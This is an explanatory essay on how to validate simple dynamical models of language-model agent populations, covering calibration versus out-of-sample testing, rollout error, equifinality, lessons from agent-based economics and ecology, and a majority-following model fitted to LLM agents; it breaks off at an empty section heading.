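# How to validate simple dynamical models of AI agent behavior

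## What these models are and what it means to validate one

A language-model agent is a program that sends a text prompt to a large language model and treats the reply as a decision, such as whether to answer yes or no, share a post, or work this month. Agents influence one another when their prompts include what other agents have just written or chosen. Experimenters usually run such groups in rounds. In each round, they give every agent some account of what the others did in the previous round and record its new reply. A trajectory is the recorded sequence of states for one agent or for the whole group. In this literature, an agent's "opinion" is the answer it gives when prompted.

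A compact model represents such a population with a few variables and parameters. Other sciences have built many of these models to describe how magnets align, how people average their friends' views, how rumours and diseases spread, and how animals form groups. Researchers now fit them to language-model agents.

One reason to use a simple model is that simulating the agents themselves is expensive and slow. Itkin (2026), in *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling*, estimates that a single run of a thousand-agent society costs tens of dollars and takes tens of hours of calls to a model provider. Measuring how an outcome depends on group size requires many runs at many sizes. But people nearly always use these simulations to study the group, such as whether it reaches agreement or whether a trend appears. For such questions, Itkin replaces each agent with a rule that has two to twelve parameters, fits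 the rule to a few hundred or a few thousand replies, and runs the society on a laptop.

The other reason is to anticipate collective outcomes. When agents share content on people's behalf, whether a post spreads depends on how the agents interact, not on any single agent's choice. Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, argue that someone should anticipate such outcomes. But a trusted model that is wrong can do damage. *[In]Credible Models* (2024), a paper on simulations in policy-making, describes a fishery model that overstated how fast cod reproduce. Its users trusted it, and the over-fishing that followed brought the North Atlantic cod close to collapse.

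The compact model has to match the behaviour of language-model agents, not of people. A separate literature uses language models to simulate people. Under the definitions in *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (2025), external validation of those simulations requires real-world data, well-studied behaviour or human judges. A compact model could pass every test against agent trajectories without showing that it describes human behaviour. *Local Predictability and Collective Fidelity in LLM-Agent Societies* (Itkin, 2026) states this limit for a study of simulated opinion dynamics.

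### A model built from nothing

Suppose 100 agents answer the same question, with two permitted answers, A and B. In each round every agent learns what share of the group answered A last time, and then answers again. Call that share x. It is the whole state of the model. The update rule is

next x = x^b / (x^b + (1 − x)^b)

and it has one parameter, b, the strength of majority-following. At b = 1 an agent that sees 60 per cent for A answers A with probability 0.60, and on average nothing moves. Above 1 the agents exaggerate the majority they see; below 1 they discount it. The rule is easier to read in odds: each round raises the ratio of A answers to B answers to the power b.

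If the group starts at 0.60 with b = 1.5, the trajectory runs 0.60, 0.65, 0.71, 0.80, 0.89, 0.96. If it starts at 0.40, the trajectory is the mirror image, moving towards B. An even split is therefore a tipping point, a starting condition at which a small change switches the group to a different outcome. The parameter b also has a tipping point, at b = 1. A large group drifts back to an even split when b is just below 1 and moves towards unanimity when b is just above 1.

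The equation describes averages, and the results for 100 agents vary around it by about five percentage points a round. If A's share starts at 0.52, B is ahead after one round in roughly one run in four, so even a perfect model could give only the probability that each option wins. The equation is also a mean-field theory, an approximation in which each agent reacts to population averages rather than to particular individuals. The approximation introduces no error here because every agent sees the average. If each agent saw only its contacts' answers, the same equation could be very inaccurate.

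### Fitting, checking and testing

Calibration means choosing a model's parameters so that it matches data. For example, an experimenter with ten recorded trajectories tries different values of b and keeps the one whose predictions best match them. Agreement with those ten trajectories is weak evidence for the model, because the experimenter chose b to produce it. Tesfatsion, in *Empirical Validation and Verification of Agent-Based Models*, therefore treats fitting existing data and forecasting new data as separate kinds of output validation.

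*An Introductory Tutorial on Verification and Validation of Simulation Models* (Sargent, 2015) defines verification as making sure that the program and its implementation are correct. Suppose the equation has all 100 agents answer at once, but a programmer lets them answer one after another, each seeing the newest share. The output still shows a plausible move toward consensus, but checking it against the hand calculation, in which a share of 0.60 should lead to 0.65 on average, exposes the mistake. Passing that check shows that the program implements the equation correctly, but not whether agents behave as the equation describes.

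Validation tests whether the calibrated model is accurate enough for a stated use, based on evidence not used to build it. Sargent defines validity relative to a purpose and a set of conditions, and recommends setting the acceptable error before development starts or very early in it. A model that is too inaccurate under even one set of intended conditions is invalid, and sufficient accuracy under many sets does not guarantee it under the rest.

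Whether a slightly inaccurate fit is good enough depends on the model's purpose. Suppose the true value of b is 1.5 and the experimenter, working from noisy data, estimates 1.3. A one-step prediction starts from the true current state and predicts only the next one. From 0.60, the model predicts 0.63 where the group goes to 0.65, and no one-step error over the five-round trajectory exceeds about three percentage points. A rollout also starts from 0.60 but then uses each prediction as the input to the next, giving 0.63, 0.66, 0.71, 0.76 and 0.82. By then the real group is at 0.96, fourteen points higher. The model is good enough for a user who only wants to know which answer wins, but not for one who needs to know the round in which A passes 90 per cent, which it predicts two rounds too late.

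The error grows because each round, measured in log-odds, multiplies the existing error by b and adds a new one. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* gives a general bound. If one round adds an error of at most ε, and the model stretches existing differences by at most a factor L, the error after T rounds is at most ε(L^T − 1)/(L − 1). With L = 0.5, the total never exceeds 2ε. With L = 1.5, the ceiling is about 13ε after five rounds and 113ε after ten. The actual error may be far smaller. As Itkin points out in the opinion-dynamics paper, a better one-step score lowers a ceiling on the group-level error but doesn't guarantee that the error itself falls, so rollouts need to be tested separately.

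A model's predictions should also be compared with those of a baseline, a simpler rule that the model must outperform to get any credit. In the example, the baseline "nothing changes" predicts 0.60 for every future round and is off by 36 points at the end. For a group that starts at 0.97 and stays there, the same rule is nearly perfect, so tiny errors on such runs are very little evidence for a compact model. A second baseline, "agents do not influence each other", predicts each agent's answer only from its own earlier answers and the round number. If it predicts as well as the compact model, the data do not support the influence term.

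Whole patterns can fail this kind of check. An economy simulated with language-model households drew attention for reproducing Okun's law, the relation between output and unemployment. Itkin found that a decision rule with no behaviour in it yields the same relation, because the relation is an accounting identity in that simulation. Matching it therefore does not validate the model.

### What was new about the test

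An out-of-sample test uses data that the modeller kept out of fitting. How much a pass shows depends on how the new data differ from the fitting data. If the model predicts fresh runs of the same 100 agents on the same question, it did not just fit noise. Predicting the results for a new question is a harder test, because b may describe the agents' behaviour on one topic and not their general habit of following majorities. New networks, new group sizes and new language models each test a different assumption, and passing one of these tests does not imply passing the others. In the opinion-dynamics study, Itkin set aside 18 of 60 questions for testing because a new run and a new question support different claims.

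Machine-learning researchers use the word "validation" differently from Sargent. They commonly split their data into training data, used to set the parameters; "validation data", used to settle choices such as how strongly to penalise large coefficients; and test data, used only to measure performance. In Sargent's sense, using the validation data is still part of building the model. A modeller who looks at the test result, adjusts b and tests again has turned the test data into calibration data too. Brown, Millington and Rounsevell (2023), in *Assessing the quality of land system models*, use the term "valibration" for repeatedly varying parameters until the model agrees with the test.

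Even a fair test measures a model's accuracy only under the conditions tested. *Grounds for trust* (2019) sets out validation in three steps, taken from the engineers William Oberkampf and Timothy Trucano: measure the model's error against experiments, extend that estimate to the conditions of intended use, and decide whether the error there meets the requirement. Most of the risk lies in the second step. According to *How to keep it adequate* (Troost, Huber and colleagues, 2023), accuracy on observed cases transfers directly to new ones only if the sample is large enough to control chance error and represents the population to which the new cases belong. Ten trajectories about tax policy may represent an eleventh, but those ten alone cannot establish whether they also represent agents with a rewritten prompt or a successor to the language model.

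### When conditions change

A phenomenological model is meant to reproduce a pattern without describing its causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* gives a common definition of such a model as one that represents only observable properties and posits no hidden mechanism. A mechanistic model has parts meant to correspond to the causes, so it should still hold when someone intervenes on them. According to Transtrum and Qiu's *Bridging Mechanistic and Phenomenological Models of Complex Biological Systems* (2015), phenomenological models use correlations to predict statistically similar experiments, while mechanistic models represent causes and so can guide someone who wants to manipulate the components.

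A value of b = 1.5 fitted only to recorded trajectories summarises how majorities grew. Suppose the operator then deletes the group's share from the prompt. If b describes how agents react to that share, the growth should stop, because the agents no longer see it. If the share had been rising because the language model leans towards A anyway, it will keep rising. Different causes can produce much the same curve, which modellers call equifinality, so the curve alone gives no grounds for predicting the effect of the deletion. In ecology, the 2013 paper *Predictive systems ecology* rejects extrapolating phenomenological descriptions beyond existing conditions and calls for models of the underlying processes instead. Troost and colleagues likewise hold that once conditions change fundamentally, prediction has to rest on knowledge of the system's internal structure.

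A compact model can still be mechanistic rather than phenomenological. Transtrum and Qiu started from a 48-parameter model of a signalling pathway in cells and reduced its adaptive behaviour to a single number, the ratio between the time scales of first response and recovery, which they could still express in terms of the original reaction rates. They also concede that nobody can precisely separate mechanistic models from phenomenological ones.

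### Asking one agent thousands of times

The causes of group behavior are hard to identify in humans. Outside small controlled experiments, researchers must infer from observational data how a person reacts to others, and people may behave differently in a laboratory than at home. Language-model agents remove much of this difficulty. A researcher writes a prompt that describes a social situation, sends it as many times as necessary and counts the replies, then changes one item in the prompt and repeats the process. This gives a response function, which is the probability that one agent takes an action given what it is shown about the others. Baumann and Starnini add that an agent with the same prompt behaves the same way in the measurement as in the population.

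In the example with 100 agents, the response function is the update rule itself, so the example shows why repeated sampling is useful. Values of 0.95 and 1.05 for b lead a large group to opposite outcomes. Yet at a share of 0.80, the probability that a single agent answers A is 0.79 with the first value and 0.81 with the second. Two hundred replies give a standard error of almost three percentage points, which is too large to distinguish the two. Three thousand replies reduce it to 0.7 points, which is small enough. A psychologist could not ask one person the same question 3,000 times under the same conditions, because the person would remember earlier answers.

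*Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* fits its parameters only to single decisions, never to the group's outcome, so comparing predicted and actual outcomes is always an out-of-sample test.

The measurement must cover everything the agents respond to. Baumann and Starnini sent 200 queries for each combination of how many contacts an agent has and how many of them have shared a post. This took about two million queries per post for one language model, one prompt and agents without memory. If agents see only the quantities the researcher varied, probability theory implies that the measured response should agree with the full simulation. Memory, a persona or the text of other agents' arguments would each require more measurement. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) cites critical reviews that report sensitivity to prompt wording and model version, so a measured response function may not hold after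 either changes.

Researchers might write "the model agrees with the data" in an abstract because b = 1.5 fits ten runs on a single question, or because b = 1.5, measured on one agent, predicted the final share on twenty questions that weren't used in the fitting. Readers therefore need to find out what the researchers fitted, what they predicted, and what was new about the test.

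## What agent-based modelling learned about fit and prediction

Suppose an opinion starts with 10 per cent of a large population of agents and spreads. After t rounds, the share who hold it is

x(t) = 1 / (1 + 9e^(−0.6t))

That gives 10, 17, 27, 40, 55, 69, 80, 88 and 93 per cent over successive rounds. The share rises slowly, then fast, then slowly again, much like the total number of cases in an epidemic. A reader might conclude from this pattern that the agents are persuading one another.

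A simple contagion model produces this curve. In the model, agents can switch at any moment during a round and never switch back. Each agent without the opinion adopts it at a rate of 0.6x, where x is the share of agents who already hold it. The share therefore grows at the rate 0.6x(1 − x), and solving that equation from a starting share of 0.10 gives the formula above. Each round multiplies the ratio of holders to non-holders by e^0.6, or about 1.8.

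But agents that never influence each other can produce it too. Suppose a tenth of them hold the opinion from the start and each of the others switches at its own preset time. If a third of the others switch before round 3, half before round 4 and 92 per cent before round 8, and the other switching times are chosen to match, the population follows exactly the same curve. Because the modeller can choose the times freely, this model can reproduce any curve that never falls.

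Data on individual agents may not distinguish the two models. In the contagion model, non-holders switch at the rate 0.6x by definition. They switch at the same rate in the preset-time model, because the numbers of holders and non-holders are the same in both models at every moment. An analyst who plots the switching rate against the share of holders the agents could see gets the same straight line from both, and could easily mistake it for a measurement of influence.

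An experiment can distinguish the two models. Before the first round, the experimenter gives the opinion to randomly chosen agents who lack it, until 20 per cent hold it. Under contagion, the odds start at 1 to 4 instead of 1 to 9. They grow about sixfold over three rounds, to 1.5 to 1, so 60 per cent hold the opinion at round 3. With preset times, the extra holders persuade nobody, but a third of the remaining 80 per cent still switch on schedule, so 47 per cent hold the opinion at round 3.

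The random choice is essential. If the experimenter compared the group with a different one that happened to start at 20 per cent, that group's members might have earlier switching times, and the preset-time model could also reach 60 per cent. When the experimenter measures also matters, because by round 8 the two predictions are nearly the same, at 97 and 94 per cent.

Another test keeps the starting share the same and compares repeated runs. When agents switch independently, at times drawn afresh for each run, chance early and late switches largely cancel out, and the share at round 3 in groups of 100 has a standard deviation of about 4.5 percentage points. Under contagion, the standard deviation is about 8 points because a few extra conversions at the start lead to more later.

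| | Contagion | Preset times |
|---|---|---|
| Share at round 3, starting from 10% | 40% | 40% |
| Share at round 8, starting from 10% | 93% | 93% |
| Share at round 3, starting from 20% | 60% | 47% |
| Share at round 8, starting from 20% | 97% | 94% |
| Standard deviation between runs at round 3 (100 agents, starting from 10%) | 8 points | 4.5 points |

Five runs with the extra holders are enough to tell 60 per cent from 47, but too few to measure the spread between runs. A standard deviation estimated from five runs is uncertain by about a third, and one estimated from twenty runs by about a sixth. The spread is also easier to misread, because anything that shifts every agent's switching time in the same run, such as an unannounced update to the language model, will make the runs differ more even if no agent influences another.

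### Three ways a good fit can mislead

Contagion and preset times fit the curve equally well, which is a case of equifinality. Averaging a thousand more runs from 10 per cent would estimate the curve more precisely but would not separate the two explanations.

A related problem arises even when the modeller has the right mechanism. Suppose the mechanism is contagion, and the rate of 0.6 is the number of other agents each agent reads per round multiplied by the chance that a holder it reads will persuade it. Six readings with a 0.1 chance of persuasion give the same rate as one reading with a 0.6 chance. The curve depends only on the product, so data on the share can't determine the two values separately, however precise the data are. Modellers call such parameters unidentifiable. The same problem occurs in epidemics, where modellers often can't separate transmission from recovery using early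 case counts.

Both pairs of values give the same forecast until an operator limits every agent to one reading per round. If agents had been reading six others, the rate drops to 0.1 and the opinion reaches only 20 per cent by round 8. If they had been reading one all along, the rate stays the same and the opinion reaches 93 per cent.

Overfitting is a different problem, in which a modeller adjusts the model until it reproduces the accidents of the recorded run as well as whatever would recur in the next one. For example, a polynomial with nine coefficients passes through all nine recorded shares, from round 0 to round 8, which is a better fit than contagion would achieve on real data. But its forecast for round 9 adds and subtracts those shares with weights as large as 126. If each recorded share has an independent error of one percentage point, those errors alone give the forecast a standard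 deviation of 220 points.

More runs help prevent overfitting because random variation averages out, but only a different kind of observation, such as the effect of starting with more holders, helps with equifinality.

In a similar argument in psychology, Roberts and Pashler's *How persuasive is a good fit* (2000) objected to the habit of believing a theory with free parameters because it fits the data closely. They argued that a reader also needs to know what range of results the theory could not have fitted, how firmly the data rule out those results, and how likely it was that the result would differ from the one observed.

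All three matter for the spreading opinion. The preset-time model could have fitted any rising curve because its times are free parameters, so its success is almost no evidence for it. The contagion model is easier to refute, because no values of its two free parameters, the starting share and the rate, would have fitted an opinion that stalled at 60 per cent. But in groups of 20 agents, chance alone moves the share at round 3 by ten points or more, so a single run would be consistent with many curves. And if the opinion is the correct answer to an easy sum, almost any theory would predict that it spreads to nearly the whole group.

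Roberts and Pashler also said that they knew of no lasting theory whose early support came only from good fits that left it unclear whether the theory could have failed. Rodgers and Rowe offered six counterexamples. In their *Reply to Rodgers and Rowe (2002)*, Roberts and Pashler accepted that the three from outside psychology, including Kepler's, were good science, but said this was because anyone could see how the theory limited the possible results, and so how the data might have contradicted it. They found flaws in the three psychological examples. The dispute was therefore mainly about what has to accompany a good fit to make it persuasive. Vanpaemel (2020), in *Strong theory testing using the prior predictive and the data prior*, also treats a test as strong if the theory might plausibly have failed it. His tools compare the results a theory predicts before anyone fits it with the results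 that seemed plausible beforehand.

### Stylised facts and indirect calibration

Agent-based modellers give many simulated individuals simple rules, let them interact, and study what the group does. In Thomas Schelling's famous 1971 model of residential segregation, individual moves produce separate neighbourhoods. *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) points out that the model seemed to trace segregation to people's dislike of the other group, and left out explanations such as structural racism and red-lining, the refusal of loans in particular districts. Different causes can produce the same pattern (equifinality), so someone who accepts the model's explanation because the pattern looks right may overlook the remedies that other explanations suggest.

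Economists who built agent-based models usually tested them against "stylised facts", broad statistical regularities such as the distribution of firm sizes. Windrum, Fagiolo and Moneta (2007) surveyed the practice in *Empirical Validation of Agent-Based Models* and found that modellers mostly tried to reproduce properties of past data and less often tried to predict anything outside the sample. To validate early models of technological change, modellers did little more than compare a handful of runs with some very general facts. Those models had so many adjustable parts that a few matches were easy to get.

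A more careful procedure, indirect calibration, has four steps. The modeller first chooses the stylised facts to explain, and second writes rules for individuals that stay as close as possible to the evidence on how real people and firms behave. Third, the modeller searches the parameter values and keeps only the combinations under which the model reproduces the facts. Finally, the modeller studies the remaining combinations to learn what drives the result, and looks for new regularities to check against data.

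Windrum and colleagues illustrate the search with the Beveridge curve, the tendency of unemployment to be lower when there are more job vacancies. For each combination of parameters, the modeller runs the simulation many times and records the slope of the relation between vacancies and unemployment in each run, which gives a distribution of slopes. The modeller drops the combination if the slope observed in the real economy is too improbable under that distribution.

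Suppose the stylised fact is "starting from 10 per cent, the opinion passes 90 per cent within eight rounds". Every contagion rate above 0.55 survives, and so does every set of preset times under which about nine in ten of the initial non-holders have switched by then. Windrum and colleagues' main criticism is that when the facts are very general, a model can pass without explaining anything, because the test excludes too little. They also object that when many combinations survive, the procedure doesn't determine what a difference between the results of two of them means. It might describe what would happen if a government changed a policy, or only how little the modeller knows about the one real economy.

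They also give real examples of different models fitting the same data equally well. A 1982 model by Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter, in which firms search for better techniques, reproduced the historical paths of output, capital, labour and wages. Conventional growth models reproduce them too, from quite different assumptions. Many different random processes can also produce the typical distribution of firm sizes, in which a few firms are very large. Similarly, a model that reproduces an aggregate pattern researchers report among real AI agents may still rest on the wrong assumptions.

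Some modellers tried to improve validation by using more detail about a single case. In the "history-friendly" approach, they build a model from the record of one industry and compare a simulated history with the actual one. Windrum and colleagues object that a great many combinations of parameters could produce the same history, and that one simulated history may not be typical of the model that produced it. They add that the history-friendly model of the computer industry really followed one company, IBM.

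Two of their proposed remedies also apply to language-model agents. The first is to require the model to reproduce many facts at once, since fewer processes can produce all of them. The second is to test the rules for individuals separately from the group's behaviour. In economics, the data for this test are scarce and may have to come from extensive laboratory experiments. For language-model agents, researchers can collect the data by prompting the agents repeatedly.

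Economists can also rarely observe the spread between runs. Even if the process behind an industry never changed, its history would be only one random outcome of that process, and nobody could say whether it was typical. A researcher with language-model agents can restart the same group as often as the budget allows.

Moss (2008), in *Alternative Approaches to the Empirical Validation of Agent-Based Models*, disputed this account of the field. He placed models on a spectrum from theory-driven to evidence-driven and asked which validation criteria suit each kind. Fagiolo, Guerini and colleagues (2017), in *Validation of Agent-Based Models in Economics and Finance*, judged that the methods had advanced substantially in the ten years after the survey.

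### Several patterns at once

Ecologists developed the demand for joint agreement into a general strategy. In *Pattern-oriented modeling of agent-based complex systems*, Grimm, Revilla and colleagues (2005) proposed it as a common framework for designing, testing and analysing bottom-up models. The modeller collects several patterns, observed at different levels of the system, and keeps only the versions of the model that reproduce all of them. The combination can be hard to reproduce even though each pattern alone may be weak evidence.

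The spreading opinion shows why. Suppose real groups of 100 agents give the S-shaped average and a standard deviation of 8 points between runs. A model with only preset switching times doesn't reproduce that variation. Adding a shock that moves everyone's switching time earlier in some runs and later in others can make it match both patterns. But the model still lacks any influence between agents, so it predicts about 47 per cent, not 60, after the experimenter doubles the initial holders. Observing single agents that see no holders would test the model again, because such an agent should still switch if times are preset but never does under pure contagion.

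The patterns have to differ enough to rule out different rival models. Counting the shares at rounds 3, 4 and 5 of one trajectory as three separate patterns makes the test look harder than it was, because almost any smooth rise that matches two of them will come close to the third.

Any patterns the modeller used to choose between versions of a model count as calibration data, however many there are. The chosen model still needs to predict something that wasn't used to select it.

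*From theory to practice in pattern-oriented modelling* (2021), a review in *Biological Reviews*, found that ecologists were producing agent-based models at a rapidly growing rate, but that explicit use of pattern-oriented modelling had not increased.

### A forecasting contest

Economists had long complained that agent-based models have so many parameters that they can match any pattern in real data, and that they forecast poorly. In *Economic forecasting with an agent-based model*, Poledna, Miess and colleagues (2023) tried to answer both complaints with a model of the Austrian economy. It contains millions of agents, including households, banks, a government and firms in 64 industries.

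They limited the room for overfitting by taking parameters directly from national accounts, census data and business statistics, or calculating them from accounting identities, instead of adjusting them until the output resembled the economy. They estimated parameters statistically only for processes the model takes as given, such as demand for exports. The simulated agents follow rules of thumb and predict growth and inflation by extrapolating from the previous value, with coefficients they learn from the data.

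For each forecast, Poledna and colleagues calibrated the model on statistics up to a reference quarter, so that it exactly reproduced that quarter's output and the size of each industry. Then they ran it forward many times with random shocks, so each forecast was a rollout. They measured accuracy by the root mean squared error, which is the square root of the average squared forecast error and gives large misses extra weight.

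The competitors were standard economic forecasting models. An autoregression (AR) predicts a variable from its own past values. A vector autoregression (VAR) predicts several variables together, each from the recent values of all of them, and a vector error correction model (VECM) adds long-run relations between the variables. Of the competitors, only the dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) model describes how an economy works. It derives the economy's path from the decisions of forward-looking households and firms, and central banks use models of this type for forecasting and policy.

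The first of three exercises compared the agent-based model with the VAR and the VECM. The second compared it with the DSGE model on output, inflation, household consumption and investment. In the third, the forecasters gave the model the paths of imports, exports and government consumption. Success in this exercise shows that a model can work out the domestic consequences of given outside conditions, but not that it can predict those conditions.

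Over the three exercises, Poledna and colleagues concluded that the agent-based model "can compete" with the VAR and DSGE models, which is roughly a tie. This is a more modest claim than the one in the 2020 working paper *Economic Forecasting with an Agent-Based Model*, where Poledna, Miess and Hommes wrote that the model could "significantly outperform" those benchmarks in the long run. Still, by Poledna and colleagues' own account, no earlier agent-based model had managed even a tie. They also say that their DSGE model is a standard one, and that adding financial frictions, less than fully rational expectations or differences between households might improve it.

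Only the quarters after the reference date were new in this test; the country and statistical sources were the same. The later *Forecasting Macroeconomic Dynamics using a Calibrated Data-Driven Agent-based Model* (2024) builds on the Austrian design, adds housing, credit and differences in wealth between individuals, and covers all 38 member countries of the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies. Its out-of-sample forecasts were more accurate than those of both the model of Poledna and colleagues and an AR(1), an autoregression that uses only the latest value, and the differences were highly statistically significant. Results across 38 economies are stronger evidence than results from one, although a statistically significant difference need not be large.

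Poledna and colleagues also applied their model to the COVID-19 lockdowns, and forecast that Austria's recovery could take several years. They note that the country's main forecasting institutions expected something similar. But those institutions could all have been wrong, so agreeing with them doesn't test the model in the way the three exercises did.

### Is prediction enough?

The agent-based model, which has millions of agents, produced forecasts about as good as those of a VAR, which has none. If forecasts are all anyone wants, simulating the agents seems to be wasted effort.

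Milton Friedman gave the classic defence of that attitude in a 1953 essay on method. He held that economists should judge a theory by how well it predicts the phenomena it is meant to explain, not by the realism of its assumptions. Philosophers call the general position instrumentalism, the view that a theory is a tool for prediction and its parts need not describe the world. Windrum and colleagues doubt that mainstream economists ever followed it consistently, because a real instrumentalist would change any assumption if doing so improved the forecasts, whereas economists held on to perfect rationality.

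The position has good arguments behind it. Someone who only needs to forecast the next run from 10 per cent loses nothing by using preset times, even if the agents are actually persuading one another. The modeller also avoids making claims about what happens inside a language model when it changes its answer, which would be very hard to check.

The reply is that people often want a forecast in order to decide what to do. Suppose the opinion is harmful and an operator considers replacing half of its initial holders with ordinary non-holders, so that 5 per cent of the group holds it at the start. If the opinion spreads by contagion, this lowers the share at round 3 from 40 per cent to 24 per cent, but if agents switch at preset times, the share falls only to 37 per cent. The two models match past runs equally well but lead to opposite conclusions about whether the measure is worthwhile. Before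 trying it, the operator can choose between the models only by knowing what makes the agents switch. Robert Lucas made the best-known form of this argument in economics in 1976. He argued that a relation estimated under one policy may not hold under another, because people change their behaviour when the policy changes.

Friedman's defenders can reply that predicting the effects of an intervention is still prediction, so a model that gets them wrong fails by Friedman's own standard, provided it was meant to predict such effects. On this reading, the two sides agree about what would count against a model but disagree about what to believe before anyone has tested it.

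That difference is smaller than the slogans imply, and smaller still where experiments are easy to run. An experimenter who has halved the number of agents initially holding an opinion in fifty groups can forecast the result in the fifty-first from those results, without knowing the mechanism. Forecasting the effect of an untried intervention, however, requires an account of the causes. A model doesn't provide one simply because its parts are named after real things. The preset-time model includes agents, opinions and moments of decision, but it is wrong about why the opinion spreads. To rely on a mechanistic model for a new intervention, its user needs evidence for the model's parts, or at least a record of success with other kinds of intervention.

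### How researchers validate simulations built on language models

When language models became good enough to play the individuals in a simulation, agent-based modellers could use agents that talk and remember. Larooij and Törnberg reviewed how the resulting studies handled validation. They searched the Scopus database in March 2025, found 209 papers, checked reference lists for more, and kept 35 that had several interacting language-model agents and aimed to reproduce human social behaviour.

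Of the 35 studies, 15 relied solely on subjective assessment, and 22 used it as their main method. Subjective assessment meant asking researchers, paid online workers or another language model whether the behaviour seemed believable, or arguing that it resembled a well-known social pattern. About half of the studies included some objective comparison with outside evidence. By main technique, 14 studies compared their results with known social patterns, 12 used human or human-like judgement, 12 used data from people, and one relied mainly on checks of internal consistency. Some studies are counted more than once. One person did the coding, so another reader might have classified some papers differently, but only large changes would make the overall picture reassuring.

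Larooij and Törnberg judged the studies by three requirements. Validation should concern the outcome or mechanism that the simulation is for. It should rest on evidence from people, not plausibility alone. The results should also hold up over several runs. Studies often failed the first requirement even when they had good data. For example, researchers commonly simulate social media to show how a change in the ranking algorithm would affect users, yet they checked whether the agents' posts were written like human posts. Larooij and Törnberg would prefer tests of when agents share, how they respond to what they see, and with whom they form ties.

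Comparing simulations with known social patterns raises a problem that older agent-based models did not have, because language models are trained on social science. If simulated users form echo chambers, the cause may be their interaction, or it may be papers about echo chambers in the training data. This is another case of equifinality, and training data is nearly always available as the rival explanation. A simulated pattern may also have the wrong strength. One study in the review reproduced the "herd effect" on Reddit, in which early votes on a comment sway later ones, but the effect was stronger among the agents than among people. Checking only whether the effect was present would have missed this difference.

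The studies met the requirement of several runs least often, and most relied on a single run. The preprint, *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?*, stated that none had done the sensitivity analysis they needed, which checks how the results change when the parameters do. The published version more cautiously describes a widespread failure. A single run can't show how much repeated runs differ or what happens when twice as many agents start with the opinion, so such a study could not have distinguished contagion from adoption at preset times.

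Larooij and Törnberg blame the cost of running the models. In their example, 100 agents interact ten times per step for 100 steps, which takes 100,000 calls to a language model. With OpenAI's cheapest model in June 2025, a run cost $5. Testing ten values for each of two parameters, with ten repetitions of every combination, takes 1,000 runs and costs $5,000. With the larger GPT-4.1, a run cost $100, so the same 1,000 runs would have cost $100,000. The figure in their review is $500,000, which is inconsistent with the prices it lists.

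A compact model of AI agents is easier to validate than the simulations in the review because researchers can generate test data without human subjects. But the model doesn't make running the real agents any cheaper, and researchers who can afford only a few runs have to choose between repeating one condition and trying new ones.

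## Majority following and naming games: does a law found at one group size hold at another?

Large groups of agents take much more computation to test than small ones. If every prompt lists the opinions of all the other agents, a round among 1,000 agents takes 100 times as many calls as a round among ten, and each prompt is about 100 times as long. Researchers would avoid most of that computation if a law measured in small groups also held in large ones.

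Whether a result carries over to a larger group depends largely on what each agent sees. Agents see the whole group's opinions in the majority-following experiments, but only their own last few encounters in the naming game.

### A law with one parameter

*AI agents can coordinate via majority-following beyond human scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2026) tests whether agents come to agree on an arbitrary choice without being asked to agree. Each agent's opinion is a letter, k or z, and half the agents start with each. At every step, the program picks one agent at random, sends it a list of all the other agents with their current opinions, and asks which opinion it wants to support. The agent has no memory, and the list leaves out its own opinion. A round is N steps for a group of N agents, so each agent answers once a round on average.

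The choice of letters matters because language models favour some words over others. The 2025 preprint *AI Agents Can Coordinate Beyond Human Scale* shows that models offered "yes" and "no" strongly favour "yes". The bias was weak with k and z, and randomly swapping the letters during a run cancelled what remained. The results therefore concern choices on which the language model has almost no preference of its own.

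Groups of 50 agents running GPT-4 Turbo or Claude 3 Opus reached unanimity within ten rounds in all 20 runs. Groups running Claude 3 Haiku or GPT-3.5 Turbo never did. Llama 3 70B groups moved towards agreement but didn't reach unanimity before the rounds ended.

To explain these differences, De Marzo and colleagues measured how an agent's choice depends on the list. They describe the group by m, the number of agents holding the first opinion minus the number holding the second, divided by N. An even split is m = 0, and unanimity is m = 1 or −1. The probability that an agent chooses the first opinion approximately followed

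P(m) = ½[tanh(βm) + 1]

Here tanh, the hyperbolic tangent, is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1. The single parameter β is the "majority force". At β = 0 the agent picks either option with equal probability, and at very large β it always joins the majority.

The same formula appears in the Curie-Weiss model of a magnet, in which every atom points up or down and is pulled equally by all the others. It gives the probability that an atom points up, with β as the inverse of temperature. Atoms point at random when the magnet is hot and line up when it is cold. This match is useful because physicists have already worked out how such a system behaves, but it isn't evidence that agents resemble atoms. The formula is also the logistic curve, 1/(1 + e^(−2βm)), which statisticians routinely fit to all kinds of yes-or-no choices.

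Near an even split, β has the same effect as the parameter b in the earlier example of 100 agents, with the same tipping point at 1. The two rules differ near unanimity. In the earlier example, a unanimous group stayed unanimous forever. Under the Curie-Weiss rule, an agent that sees a unanimous group still picks the other opinion with probability 1/(1 + e^(2β)), which makes it harder for large groups to reach unanimity.

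### A worked case: 50 agents with β = 1.5

Suppose 30 of 50 agents hold the first opinion, so m = 0.2. The next agent chooses that opinion with probability ½[tanh(0.3) + 1], or 0.65, which is more than the 60 per cent who already hold it. The majority therefore tends to grow. It stops growing, on average, at the value m* that satisfies

m* = tanh(βm*)

One way to solve this is to start from a guess and repeatedly feed the result back in. Starting from 0.20, the values are 0.29, 0.41, 0.55, 0.68, 0.77 and 0.82, and they eventually settle at 0.86, which means 46 or 47 agents on one side and three or four on the other. If β is 1 or less, the same procedure shrinks every guess to zero, so the group has no lasting majority.

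A β of 1.5 thus produces a firm majority, but not unanimity. If all 50 agents agreed, each would stray with probability 1/(1 + e³), or 4.7 per cent, so two or three would stray in a typical round. The group reaches unanimity easily only when fewer than about one agent strays per round. The chance of straying is close to e^(−2β), so this requires N × e^(−2β) to be below 1, or β to be above (ln N)/2. For 50 agents this coordination threshold is 1.96.

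De Marzo and colleagues derive the threshold differently, by comparing the gap between m* and 1 with the typical size of random fluctuations. This gives (ln 2N)/2, which is 2.30 for 50 agents, but they drop the 2 inside the logarithm. Keeping it would lower the estimated maximum group size by a factor of up to two, so such estimates are rough.

Below the threshold, a group can still become unanimous by chance. Starting from an even split with β = 1.5, the model takes on average about 19 rounds to reach unanimity with 50 agents, about 110 with 100 agents, and about 15,000 with 200. Most ten-round runs with 50 agents would therefore end before the group is unanimous. These figures assume that β stays at 1.5 as the group grows.

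### What they fitted and what they predicted

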